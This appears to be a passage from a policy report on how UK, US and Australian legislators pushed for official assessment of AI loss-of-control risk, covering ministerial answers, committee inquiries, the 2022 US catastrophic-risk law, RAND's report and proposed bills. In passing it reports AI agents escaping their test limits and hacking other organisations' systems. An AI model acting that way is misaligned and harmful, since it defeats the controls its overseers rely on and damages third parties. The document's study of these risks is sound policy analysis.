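Lord Leong, replying for the government, neither accepted nor rejected Fairfax's requests. He said that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and that a research programme on controllable AI would distribute up to £15 million. He said most AI should be regulated at the point of use, meaning by each sector's existing regulator. He acknowledged that some experts expected human-level AI by 2030 and said the government was preparing for rapid progress, but did not say how. He did not respond to Goldsmith's question about shutdown mechanisms. He also did not mention DSIT's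 risk register, which would have been an obvious answer to Foster if it existed by then.

Peers learned more about whether legislation was coming by interrupting Leong than from his prepared speech. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether regulating at the point of use gave the developers of general-purpose AI a free pass. Leong replied that AI had several layers and that the government was still trying to find out which to regulate. When Kidron pressed him further, he said that in his personal view it would be very difficult to cover everything in one AI bill.

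Leong returned on 22 January to answer an oral question about whether the country was adequately prepared for AI (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked what specific mechanisms ministers were establishing to keep meaningful human control over increasingly autonomous systems. Leong called this an interesting point, then brought up the moon landing, Henry Ford and the £500 million that the government was putting into British AI, a figure he used in three separate answers. When Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, from his own party, asked for a timetable for legislation on superintelligence, he responded by describing the existing approach to regulation.

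One specific answer Leong gave that day claimed too much. He told Lord Howell of Guildford that the government was making sure AISI did all the necessary tests to ensure safety before any product came out. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee the institute access to new models before release. A claim like Leong's is worth following up in writing, because officials then have to defend or correct it.

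On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked about superintelligence, in an exchange that Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces from Hansard. He quoted AISI's warning of a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Baroness Lloyd replied that ministers took the institute's advice very seriously, then returned to the subject of regulating AI at the point of use. Clement-Jones pointed out that Labour had promised in its manifesto to bring in binding regulation of the most powerful models, but 18 months later had published neither a consultation nor a draft bill. Lloyd said that the government did not speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions.

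Lloyd made her most concrete remark about loss of control when Lord St John of Bletso asked which economic and labour market risks came specifically from superintelligence. She named none, but said that AISI was tracking capabilities that would test the limits of human control.

### ControlAI's campaign

Several of the peers who spoke in January had already backed a campaign by ControlAI, a group that wants tighter controls on the most powerful AI. More than 100 parliamentarians supported it by December 2025, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. The campaign's leading figures included Goldsmith, a former environment minister, and Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary. They argued that superintelligent AI could be the most dangerous technological development since nuclear weapons, and urged Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, to resist pressure from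 the White House, which opposed strict regulation.

One hundred supporters is a large number for a subject with no bill before Parliament, and they came from different parties. Even if all of them sat at Westminster, though, they would make up fewer than one in ten of its members. They also wanted different things. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, called for binding global rules with "tripwires" for highly powerful models, along with testing and off switches. Fairfax wanted to ban superintelligence, which goes much further. Neither proposal concerned the national risk assessment.

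ControlAI also helped with speeches. Fairfax began his 8 January speech by thanking the group for helping him prepare it. Ritchie said she understood from its policy advisers' briefings that nobody had a technical solution in sight, and asked the minister for the government's view.

Nobody else in the debate objected to this help, but peers are supposed to bring independent judgement, and a minister who hears the same points from several of them may be hearing from one organisation. Five of the twelve speakers cited Anthropic or its executives, and Baroness Cass said she could leave out some of her quotations because others had already used them. This repetition could also happen without coordination, since the same few remarks by AI executives appear in most press coverage. ControlAI also has wealthy backers, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

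The defence is that such help is ordinary and these peers declared it. Baroness Browning and Clement-Jones both used material from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, and Camrose relied on notes from the House of Lords Library. Ministers usually have officials to draft for them, while most peers have little staff. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, says AI companies are lobbying governments to stall regulation. If so, a campaign on the other side adds some balance. Disclosure answers most of the objection, because listeners who know where a claim comes from can discount it.

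A better criticism is that the requests were too ambitious. A minister replying to a short debate was never going to announce that superintelligence threatens extinction or promise to ban it, so asking for either made a stock reply almost inevitable. The campaign did better at changing what parliamentarians talk about, since peers raised the danger of superintelligence three times in under three weeks. One written question from Mohamed revealed more about what the government had assessed than all the speeches did.

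### Letters to the people in charge

Four MPs from four parties signed a letter on 22 April asking for a change to the register. They were Berry (Green), Victoria Collins (Liberal Democrat), Clive Lewis (Labour) and Ben Lake (Plaid Cymru). They addressed it to Darren Jones, the Cabinet Office minister who maintained the register, and to two committee chairs, either of whom could take it up if Jones ignored it. The chairs were Chi Onwurah of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee and Matt Western, whose joint committee scrutinises how government makes decisions on national security. Berry (2026) published the letter the next day in *Calling for changes to the national risk register*.

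They worried that a foreign government could use its laws to make technology companies cut off, tamper with or spy on digital systems that Britain relies on. This concern involves AI only indirectly, but the same kind of argument would work well for an AI entry in the national risk assessment.

They argued that the danger met the register's own criteria. It was plausible, they said, because the previous Parliament had acted on the same danger from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. They expected officials to reply that the existing cyber attack entries covered the problem. Any new entry has to need a different remedy from the existing ones, and they answered that this one did, because a backup system protects against foreign sanctions only if its technology comes from a country other than the one imposing them.

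The MPs then challenged the classification. Jones's officials already counted reliance on digital platforms, the dominance of global technology companies and the impact of AI as chronic risks. The MPs accepted that these made the danger worse, but said that state interference was itself "a specific and acute risk". The same reasoning applies to loss of control, which could happen suddenly even if dependence on AI grows gradually.

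The letter gives no estimate of deaths, costs or likelihood, so a department would still have to write the scenario. It does give evidence that other governments treat the danger as real. France is moving senior civil servants to software under its own control, and the German armed forces are adopting an open source office system. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Defence was contracting Palantir, an American company, for core parts of its data systems.

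The MPs also asked the government to lead a national debate on digital dependence, and to give Parliament and the public its analysis of how it manages the chronic technology risks, including AI. They complained that the published synopsis gave little indication of the problems officials had identified or of whether the remedies would work.

As with Fairfax's speech, campaigners had done some of the groundwork. The letter followed a report by the digital rights campaigners at Open Rights Group, who also made a freedom of information request for the documents, according to the group's *MPs call for publication of secret documents that outline chronic risks*. The request was a sensible addition because a minister can reply to a letter in general terms, but a department that refuses a freedom of information request has to name the legal exemption it is using.

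In June, Open Rights Group's *MPs urged to vote for a Digital Sovereignty strategy* still described the documents as classified. The register published in July had a new entry on digital resilience failure, but an accidental outage is different from the legal compulsion the MPs had described.

Committee chairs write letters too, and ministers seem to answer them quickly. Onwurah held a debate on technology sovereignty on 10 March and wrote to Narayan on 31 March. Narayan (2026) replied on 15 April, calling the subject "complex and multifaceted" and offering a discussion. Onwurah said he had failed to set out a "coherent strategy", Computer Weekly reported. After OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of their test in July, she wrote again on 4 September to ask for an update (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

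Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later. He confirmed that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject the week before, and said he had published an article in *The Times*, which he enclosed. On policy, he said only that the government was considering the full range of possible interventions. He also agreed to meet the committee in October.

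### Two committees ask for an AI bill

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025 and held ten evidence sessions. At one, on 17 December 2025, it heard from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people could control superintelligent AI, and Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work.

Narayan gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026, the day Jarvis answered Mohamed. According to the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that government regulates better when people talk about particular risks and harms. He had just come back from the AI summit in Delhi, and welcomed the international discussion's move from "abstract, very long-term questions" to problems people experience now. He called the 2023 Bletchley Park summit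 "a very insular, elite conversation". Although a department can reasonably plan for a danger that its minister prefers not to emphasise, his attitude may help to explain why he said so little about risk modelling a week later.

Baroness Chakrabarti got more out of Narayan by asking which regulators could currently block an AI system from being deployed if they found significant risks in its design. He named one example, a 2025 law that sets conditions for automated decision-making, and said that much of the rest of regulation relied on checking compliance after release. Her question about existing legal powers drew what amounts to an admission that Britain has almost no power to stop a dangerous system in advance.

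The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wanted to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and to place responsibility on whoever was best able to prevent harm, instead of letting large developers pass liability to their customers. It concentrated on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress, and gave examples such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country had an approach to AI that was "fit for purpose" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

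Ministers had two months to reply and took slightly longer. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*, they made no commitment to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory footing for AISI, and said they would keep the current framework under review. Jarvis had given a similar answer about the register.

By then Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had started its own inquiry. It opened on 13 October with former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, who explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, followed by AISI and senior officials. Hearing them all on the same day made it harder for any of them to avoid the others' claims. In the committee's announcement the next day, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security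 risks* (2026), Byrne said officials had admitted that the government had still not decided how or when it would act.

The committee published *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689) on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing. It lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, starting with "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Nobody in government has defined which harms from AI the country will tolerate, or how likely a harm has to be before somebody must act. Companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they set their own safety thresholds, which differ from company to company, and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

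*House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, from the Society for Computers & Law, describes a remedy in which ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements. Companies, the public and Parliament would be entitled to know who had set the limits and on what evidence, how to challenge them, and who would act on a breach.

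Neither the committee's summary nor its list of gaps mentions the National Risk Register. The omission is understandable because the two exercises have different purposes, and officials who score a risk for the register do not decide how much of it is acceptable. Even so, the register would have been a useful place to start, since it already has a scale of harm, named owners and independent panels, which are much of what the committee wants for AI. A threshold for AI risk would also need a description of the event it applies to, and DSIT's loss-of-control scenarios might provide that description.

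The other gaps mostly concern powers over developers. The committee found no statutory right of access to models, no independent check on companies' safety claims, and weak controls on what developers do with a system before release. It also wanted independently scrutinised safety assessments before deployment, safeguards for models that cannot be recalled once copied, clearer liability, and protection for whistleblowers.

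Two of the committee's proposals would matter directly in an emergency. One is mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, which is close to what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) had asked for in 2024. The other would let the new regulator pause high-risk training, prohibit a deployment or suspend a service, which would partly fill the gap in emergency powers that CLTR had identified in 2025. The committee wanted all this in an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

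### Which wordings got a specific answer

Nine of the exchanges above, with the specific replies first, show how much depended on the form of the question.

| Asked by | What they asked | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mohamed, 20 February | Will the next NRR include loss-of-control scenarios? | Partly specific: no yes or no, but DSIT's own register has them |
| Baroness Chakrabarti, 25 February | Which regulators can currently block an AI system? | Specific: one law named, and much of the rest applies after release |
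| Lord Clement-Jones, 8 January | Does regulating at the point of use give developers a free pass? | Specific: the government had not decided which layer to regulate |
| Byrne, 16 September | Apparently, had Narayan written to Cabinet colleagues about regulation? | Specific on that point, general on policy |
| Member asking DSIT, 20 February | What assessment has it made of the adequacy of risk modelling? | Stock: the role of AISI |
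| Member of the Lords, 23 March | What assessment have ministers made of cloud concentration? | Stock: the role of the competition regulator |
| Lord Fairfax, 8 January | What steps are ministers taking to keep AI controllable? | Mostly stock: AISI, research money, existing regulators |
| Earl Russell, 22 January | What specific mechanisms will keep humans in control? | Stock: investment in British AI |
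| Baroness Ritchie, 22 January | What is the timetable for legislation? | Stock: the existing approach to regulation |

Ministers gave the fullest answers about things that already existed, such as a document or a legal power, and about whether they had made a particular policy choice. They could answer questions that asked "what assessment" or "what steps" by describing any activity at all. Russell's question shows that adding the word "specific" does not help much on its own. Ritchie's question was precise, but ministers rarely give dates for bills they have not announced. Mohamed also asked about the future, and the useful part of the answer he received was about the present.

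Nine exchanges are too few to establish a rule, and the questions differed in other ways. Chakrabarti and Clement-Jones could press the minister in person, and Mohamed sent his question to the department that runs the register. None of the replies, including the specific ones, committed ministers to a new entry.

Still, the pattern suggests how to follow up Jarvis's reply. A member could ask how many loss-of-control scenarios the AI risk register contains, whether it scores them for likelihood and impact, and whether the Cabinet Office has considered any of them for the NSRA. Ministers might refuse to answer on security grounds, but they would find it hard to respond by describing AISI.

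A further question is who now owns that register. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in summer 2026, and DSIT's AI brief moved to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Burnham gave Narayan, the AI minister, the right to attend Cabinet and a joint post in that department and the Cabinet Office, which runs the national risk assessment.

### The Prime Minister and the AISI letter

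Burnham made the most direct ministerial statement that year about loss of control. On 30 November he appeared for the first time before the Liaison Committee, made up of the select committee chairs who question the Prime Minister. He read out passages from a letter AISI had sent him over the weekend, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported.

AISI told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. It said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could come to build better AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm.

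Burnham said the technology was at a "tipping point". He added that attackers had used AI tools in a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, although he had no evidence that they had taken personal data. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked AISI to publish its letter, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain would also use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able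 to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. The United States may not cooperate, as President Trump had dismissed the need for international guardrails (Associated Press, 2026).

Ten months earlier, Hunt had quoted AISI's warning about loss of control to a minister and received a reply about regulation at the point of use. Since then, AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems, attackers had hit a large government department, and a new Prime Minister had taken an interest. He admitted to the committee that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet, and said he was now "extremely relieved" that he had. Members who ask precise questions can bring out what officials have already done, but these events seem to have influenced what the Prime Minister was prepared to say more than the wording of the question did.

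Officials could use the AISI letter to defend either classification. The letter describes a gradual trend, which suits the chronic list, but its warning also allows for a sudden failure, and none of the four guardrails covers how emergency planners would respond to one. The passages Burnham read give no probability, so an official scoring an AI scenario would still have to find one elsewhere.

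## Requiring an assessment by law in the United States and Australia

British ministers could answer questions about losing control of AI without agreeing to score that risk for the national risk register. A legislature can remove that choice by ordering a department to deliver an assessment by a set date. The United States Congress did this in 2022 for the gravest risks of all kinds, and two senators have since proposed a tougher law covering only AI. In Australia, a Senate committee relied on an inquiry instead, and the government took about seventeen months to reply.

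### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. Peters chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which approved the bill by voice vote six weeks later. The committee's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) mentions AI in a single sentence of its explanation of why the country needed the law, as a technology that people might abuse with catastrophic results.

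By October the text was part of a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, according to the Congressional Record (2022). It became law within the defence act on 23 December. The bill placed duties only on officials, which probably helped. The Congressional Budget Office found that the committee's version contained no mandates on the private sector, so companies had little reason to oppose it.

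The committee had wanted the President to set up a new body, co-chaired from the White House. Congress instead gave the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The U.S. Code requires them to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with more than a dozen other departments and agencies. Their first report to four congressional committees was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years after that.

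The Act does not name AI. Its examples of risks are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". That wording has the advantage of covering technologies nobody has thought of yet. But officials could have satisfied the Act with a chapter on synthetic biology, so including AI was their choice.

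The Act also sets a very high threshold, defining a global catastrophic risk as one capable of significantly harming or setting back human civilisation at the global scale. The illustrative British scenario of escaped AI agents, in which 1,500 people die, would fall far below it.

### What RAND concluded about AI

Homeland security officials assigned the assessment to a research centre that the non-profit RAND runs for them. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed unclassified literature on six dangers, including AI. The department published the result around the end of October 2024, according to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*. That was ten months after the report to Congress was due, although officials may have sent the committees something earlier.

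Willis and colleagues distinguished two ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe. It could amplify existing dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, or it could cause a catastrophe itself by destabilising governments, economies and infrastructure, or by leaving people without control over their future. British officials have mostly dealt with the first, by asking the owners of existing risks to consider AI.

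They gave no probability for an AI catastrophe. Their summary calls the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and says it depends on human decisions about the safety and use of AI. They found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. They judged that the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change would rise over the next decade, but could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change.

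Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not making probabilities central to the report. First, some of the dangers have no useful record, and AI is entirely new. Researchers often fill such gaps by systematically questioning experts, but Willis and colleagues thought this would probably fall short for a risk so new, and said they would have low confidence in any estimate. Second, they argued that multiplying probability by consequence, a common way of ranking risks, would hide more than it revealed when the risks arise from processes as different as volcanic eruptions and software development.

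For each danger, they asked how it could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence was. This helps planners see which parts of a chain of events they understand and where they could intervene. It resembles the way a British drafter might break a scenario into steps, but without a percentage on each one.

This is a defensible way to handle thin evidence, but RAND did not apply it evenly. Nuclear war also depends on human decisions, yet the summary reports estimates of its likelihood this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. A range that wide is of little use for planning, but it shows how much the experts disagree. The summary gives no such range for AI. RAND describes its task as requiring estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible", so it could leave out a number and still do what the law required.

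For an emergency agency, the assessment is weakest on what to do after a catastrophe has begun. Willis and colleagues listed several ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, including pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions and being able to roll a system back. Under response and recovery, they marked AI "not applicable, given the uncertainty about potential pathways and outcomes". By contrast, they suggested warnings and large-scale evacuations for a supervolcano, which nobody can prevent.

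According to the report, the results "do not necessarily reflect official DHS [Department of Homeland Security] opinion or policy". Congress's order produced a public document on AI, but no official had to defend its contents, whereas a British department has to defend its scores to a panel.

### From an assessment to a plan

Beyond the report, the Act requires officials to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to the federal government's emergency plans, test it in a national exercise and send recommendations to Congress. RAND's researchers described their work as the foundation for these later stages.

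The blank entry for AI may therefore matter less than it seems. People need food, water and medical care after any disaster, and the committee's version of the bill required planners to assume that several kinds of infrastructure would fail at once. A strategy based on that assumption would also help after an AI failure, but it would not cover how to find copies of a runaway system or who may order a cloud computing company to shut down its servers. Planners can prepare for those tasks only if somebody has described an AI emergency in detail.

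Some of that work had begun by 2025. Stix and colleagues quote a RAND report on emergency preparedness from that year, which defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. A year earlier, RAND had left the response to an AI catastrophe blank. The law does not require the next assessment until December 2033, though officials may choose to act sooner. That interval suits slow-changing risks such as volcanoes far better than AI.

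### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was among the senators present when the committee approved the 2022 bill. On 29 September 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Unlike the 2022 bill, it would impose requirements on AI companies as well as officials, and it relies on testing AI systems.

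| | 2022 Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Homeland security secretary and FEMA | Energy secretary and developers of advanced AI |
| What they assess | Any global catastrophic risk | AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| Minimum harm | Harm to civilisation at the global scale | None for most incidents |
| First report to Congress | Within one year | Within 360 days |
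| Updates | Every ten years | Every year, until the programme ends after seven |
| Penalty for companies | None | At least $1 million a day |

The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme of classified tests, including attempts by expert attackers to defeat a system's safeguards. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include the code, the training data and the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour). The programme would also recommend ways to contain a dangerous system and plan for emergencies, the part RAND left blank. If superintelligence seemed likely, the programme would propose options to Congress, possibly including nationalisation.

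The department would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", a category that includes loss of control. This would provide a kind of evidence that RAND said was missing. But the definition is extremely broad, covering any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". On a literal reading, a chatbot that wrote 300 words when asked for 200 would qualify, and the likelihood of an incident would be close to 100% for every system tested. Officials would presumably concentrate on more serious failures, but they would have to decide for themselves which ones were serious enough to count. Stix and colleagues, who quote this definition among others, warn that the lack of an agreed and usable definition could lead to false alarms.

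The bill also sets no pass mark. A company would have to join the programme and supply the information before releasing an advanced system, but it could then release one that had performed badly. Congress would learn about the danger but would need to pass another law to act on it.

The specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, in *Review* (2025), made the opposite objection, arguing that compulsory disclosure backed by fines was already regulation and would certainly lead to more. It also noted that the bill provided no new funding. That is a serious weakness, since skilled testers are expensive and a poorly funded programme might delay releases without finding much.

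### Why the bill has not become law

The bill had not passed either chamber when the senators pressed for a vote in September 2026. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it, and in June LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed that referral as the latest action. The Lobby News' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* instead lists hearings in the homeland security committee, so the trackers differ on how much attention the bill has had.

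In their letter to congressional leaders, the senators wrote that recent hacking by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. President Trump had called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax.

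Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating a bill to compete with Hawley and Blumenthal's, together with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send in government auditors. Negotiators were also discussing letting the government block the release of an unsafe model, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. That power would fill the gap the Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves after a bad test result.

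The same talks covered a ban on states enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. According to Stix and colleagues, California already has a law under which developers should identify, respond to and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control. Depending on its final wording, a federal law could therefore create a new duty but weaken California's.

Hawley has since also turned to liability, announcing a bill in October with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Liability gives companies a reason to assess their own products, but it doesn't require them to share the results with emergency planners, and it applies mainly after damage has occurred. That month the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee also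 published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a few Republicans such as Hawley could be enough to pass one. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder, because it takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

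### The Australian inquiry and its reply

Australia's Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence reported in November 2024, and the government replied in April 2026. Hunter Jay, a software engineer who directs the Sydney AI Safety Space and had made a submission to the inquiry, wrote to the government to object. In *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*, he complained that the reply left out the two categories of risk he considered most important.

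One was misuse, such as AI helping someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure. The other was loss of control, which he thought could arrive in two to five years. He said the reply did not discuss loss of control. He welcomed the government's decision to set up an Australian AI Safety Institute, which he had recommended, but thought it was moving too slowly and had too small a budget.

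Jay is a campaigner objecting to how his own recommendations were treated. Because the inquiry was about adopting AI, a government could reasonably leave the most extreme dangers to its new institute. Jay anticipated this argument and aptly compared the reply to a report on adopting nuclear energy, which nobody would expect to omit physical safety. An institute that tests models also cannot replace a plan that assigns a department to act if a model causes an emergency. But the inquiry process did not require ministers to answer him on either point.

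### An assessment by outsiders

Australian researchers had meanwhile carried out an assessment themselves, which they described in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist, the journal of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until officials had worked out which risks existing regulators could handle. The researchers offered an answer for general-purpose AI, using the British method because Australia had no national risk assessment of its own.

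They asked 64 experts in AI and governance about five threats: unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of models that anyone can download and modify, easier access to dangerous capabilities, and developers losing control of a model. The experts estimated how likely each was to cause more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs within five years, and how bad the harm would be if it happened.

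Access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with building a biological weapon or carrying out an advanced cyber attack, ranked highest. The experts put its likelihood at 40–50%, with 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2–20 billion in damage a year if it occurred. They put the likelihood of loss of control at 10–20%, and the researchers judged it comparable to a pandemic on the British scale in both likelihood and consequence. Between 78% and 93% of the experts rated the government's measures against these threats inadequate.

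The headline figure of 40–50% is the chance of harm above a low threshold, not the chance of an event that kills hundreds. A costly cyber attack with no deaths could cross that threshold. The British method avoids this confusion by scoring a single scenario for both likelihood and impact. The headline death toll is an annual figure, so an emergency planner would first have to convert it into a single event.

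British officials assess the likelihood of malicious acts over two years. If the danger were the same every year, a 40–50% chance over five years would be about 18–24% over two, which would lower the likelihood score from 5 to 4. Loss of control would score 4 if it were treated as an accident and assessed over five years.

The experts' answers may also have depended partly on how the question was asked. They gave loss of control roughly the same chance as Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a catastrophe from misalignment without new precautions, although the harm they were asked about was far smaller. The questions differed in geography and definition, but a less severe event should normally be more likely.

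Even so, the survey showed that a small team could rank AI threats in a form that British officials would recognise, without waiting for a law. The researchers made their method and scenarios available so that agencies could repeat the exercise. No department had to, and the main complaint in the article was that nobody was responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI.

### What the legal duty secured

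The 2022 Act led to a public assessment that covered AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, and Congress did not have to persuade a minister to include it. In Britain, ministers confirmed that a department had written loss-of-control scenarios but did not offer to publish them. In Australia, the nearest equivalent to the US assessment came from a think tank. A legal duty also remains in force after the people who asked for it have moved on, which matters because interest in the subject can fade when the government changes.

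The duty to assess AI risk did not produce an estimate of likelihood, a worked scenario or a plan for responding to an AI emergency. The report was also slow to appear, and the next one is years away. Most of these gaps come from the way Congress wrote the Act. Congress could have required a range of expert estimates where firm evidence was lacking, a response plan for every danger assessed, and a new assessment of fast-moving technologies every year or two. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill requires annual updates, but it lacks a scale of harm for comparing its results with those for other emergencies.

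Legislators have not settled which department should be responsible for the risk, either. Congress gave the 2022 assessment to homeland security, which plans for disasters. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, which can run classified tests, and the rival negotiators favoured Commerce, where the government's own AI safety researchers work. An AI emergency would require all three, so a law that names only one would still have to say how that department could call on the others.

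## Judging what changed in official assessments from 2021 to 2026

No British law requires ministers to assess extreme risks from AI, so the evidence of change comes from documents that officials chose to write. Between 2021 and the end of 2026 they published three editions of the National Risk Register (NRR), the Chronic Risks Analysis (CRA) and a set of measures on AI incidents. These show fairly clearly how far the official position moved. The reasons are harder to establish because a pandemic, a public inquiry into it, much more capable AI models and several changes of Prime Minister all fell within the same few years.

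### The wording on AI, edition by edition

The December 2020 register, the last before the campaign documents of 2021, had no entry for AI. This is weak evidence of what officials thought, because the public register then only loosely followed the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA).

In August 2023 officials called AI a chronic risk in the register for the first time. They gave it only a few sentences. These offered misinformation and lost competitiveness as mild examples and mentioned the AI safety summit that the government had promised to host. Officials also promised a separate process for chronic risks, an idea the government traced to the Integrated Review Refresh, its March 2023 update of foreign and security policy.

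That process produced the CRA in July 2025. The Cabinet Office developed it with the Government Office for Science. The UK Government described it as parallel to the register, which "remains the government's principal risk assessment for acute risks". The AI entry is titled "Impacts from use and capability of Artificial Intelligence", according to BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age*. It shares a theme with three other risks: changing cyber threats, growing reliance on digital platforms, and the dominance of global technology companies.

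The word "capability" widens the subject a little, from the effects of using AI, which the 2023 examples were about, to dangers that come from what a system can do, such as escaping its operators. But the title still describes a trend, and an emergency planner cannot estimate the likelihood of "impacts" within five years.

The UK Government's 2025 register left the detail on chronic risks to the CRA. According to its table of contents, the register covers them in two pages at the end of the method chapter, well before the summaries of individual risks that planners use.

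In July 2026 officials gave AI more space. The UK Government's guide to the new edition includes a paragraph on technology and AI as developments that needed extra attention, and says that officials continue to monitor how AI affects the risks in the register. It still lists AI as a chronic risk under a separate method. A Cabinet Office progress report published the same day described AI as a source of large, overlapping risks to the economy, jobs and social trust, and mentioned rising cyber attacks on supply chains and deepfakes that spread false news. The report's paragraph on AI does not mention AI agents or loss of control, although officials in another department had already written scenarios for loss of control.

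| Document | How officials treated AI | A scored scenario for AI itself |
|---|---|---|
| Register, 2020 | No entry | None |
| Register, 2023 | A chronic risk, in a few sentences | None |
| CRA, 2025 | One of 26 chronic risks | Not applicable, because it covers trends and not events |
| Register, 2025 | A chronic risk, with the detail in the CRA | None |
| Register, 2026 | A chronic risk and a factor in acute ones | None announced |

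### Whether the 2026 register has an AI scenario

Officials announced seven new risks in July 2026. The UK Government's guide describes seven additions, none of them an AI scenario: a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, digital resilience failure, interference in democracy, serious disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas transmission network. The Cabinet Office's announcement doesn't include AI either, but it does list a cyber attack on police systems, which the guide omits, so officials seem to have counted in two different ways.

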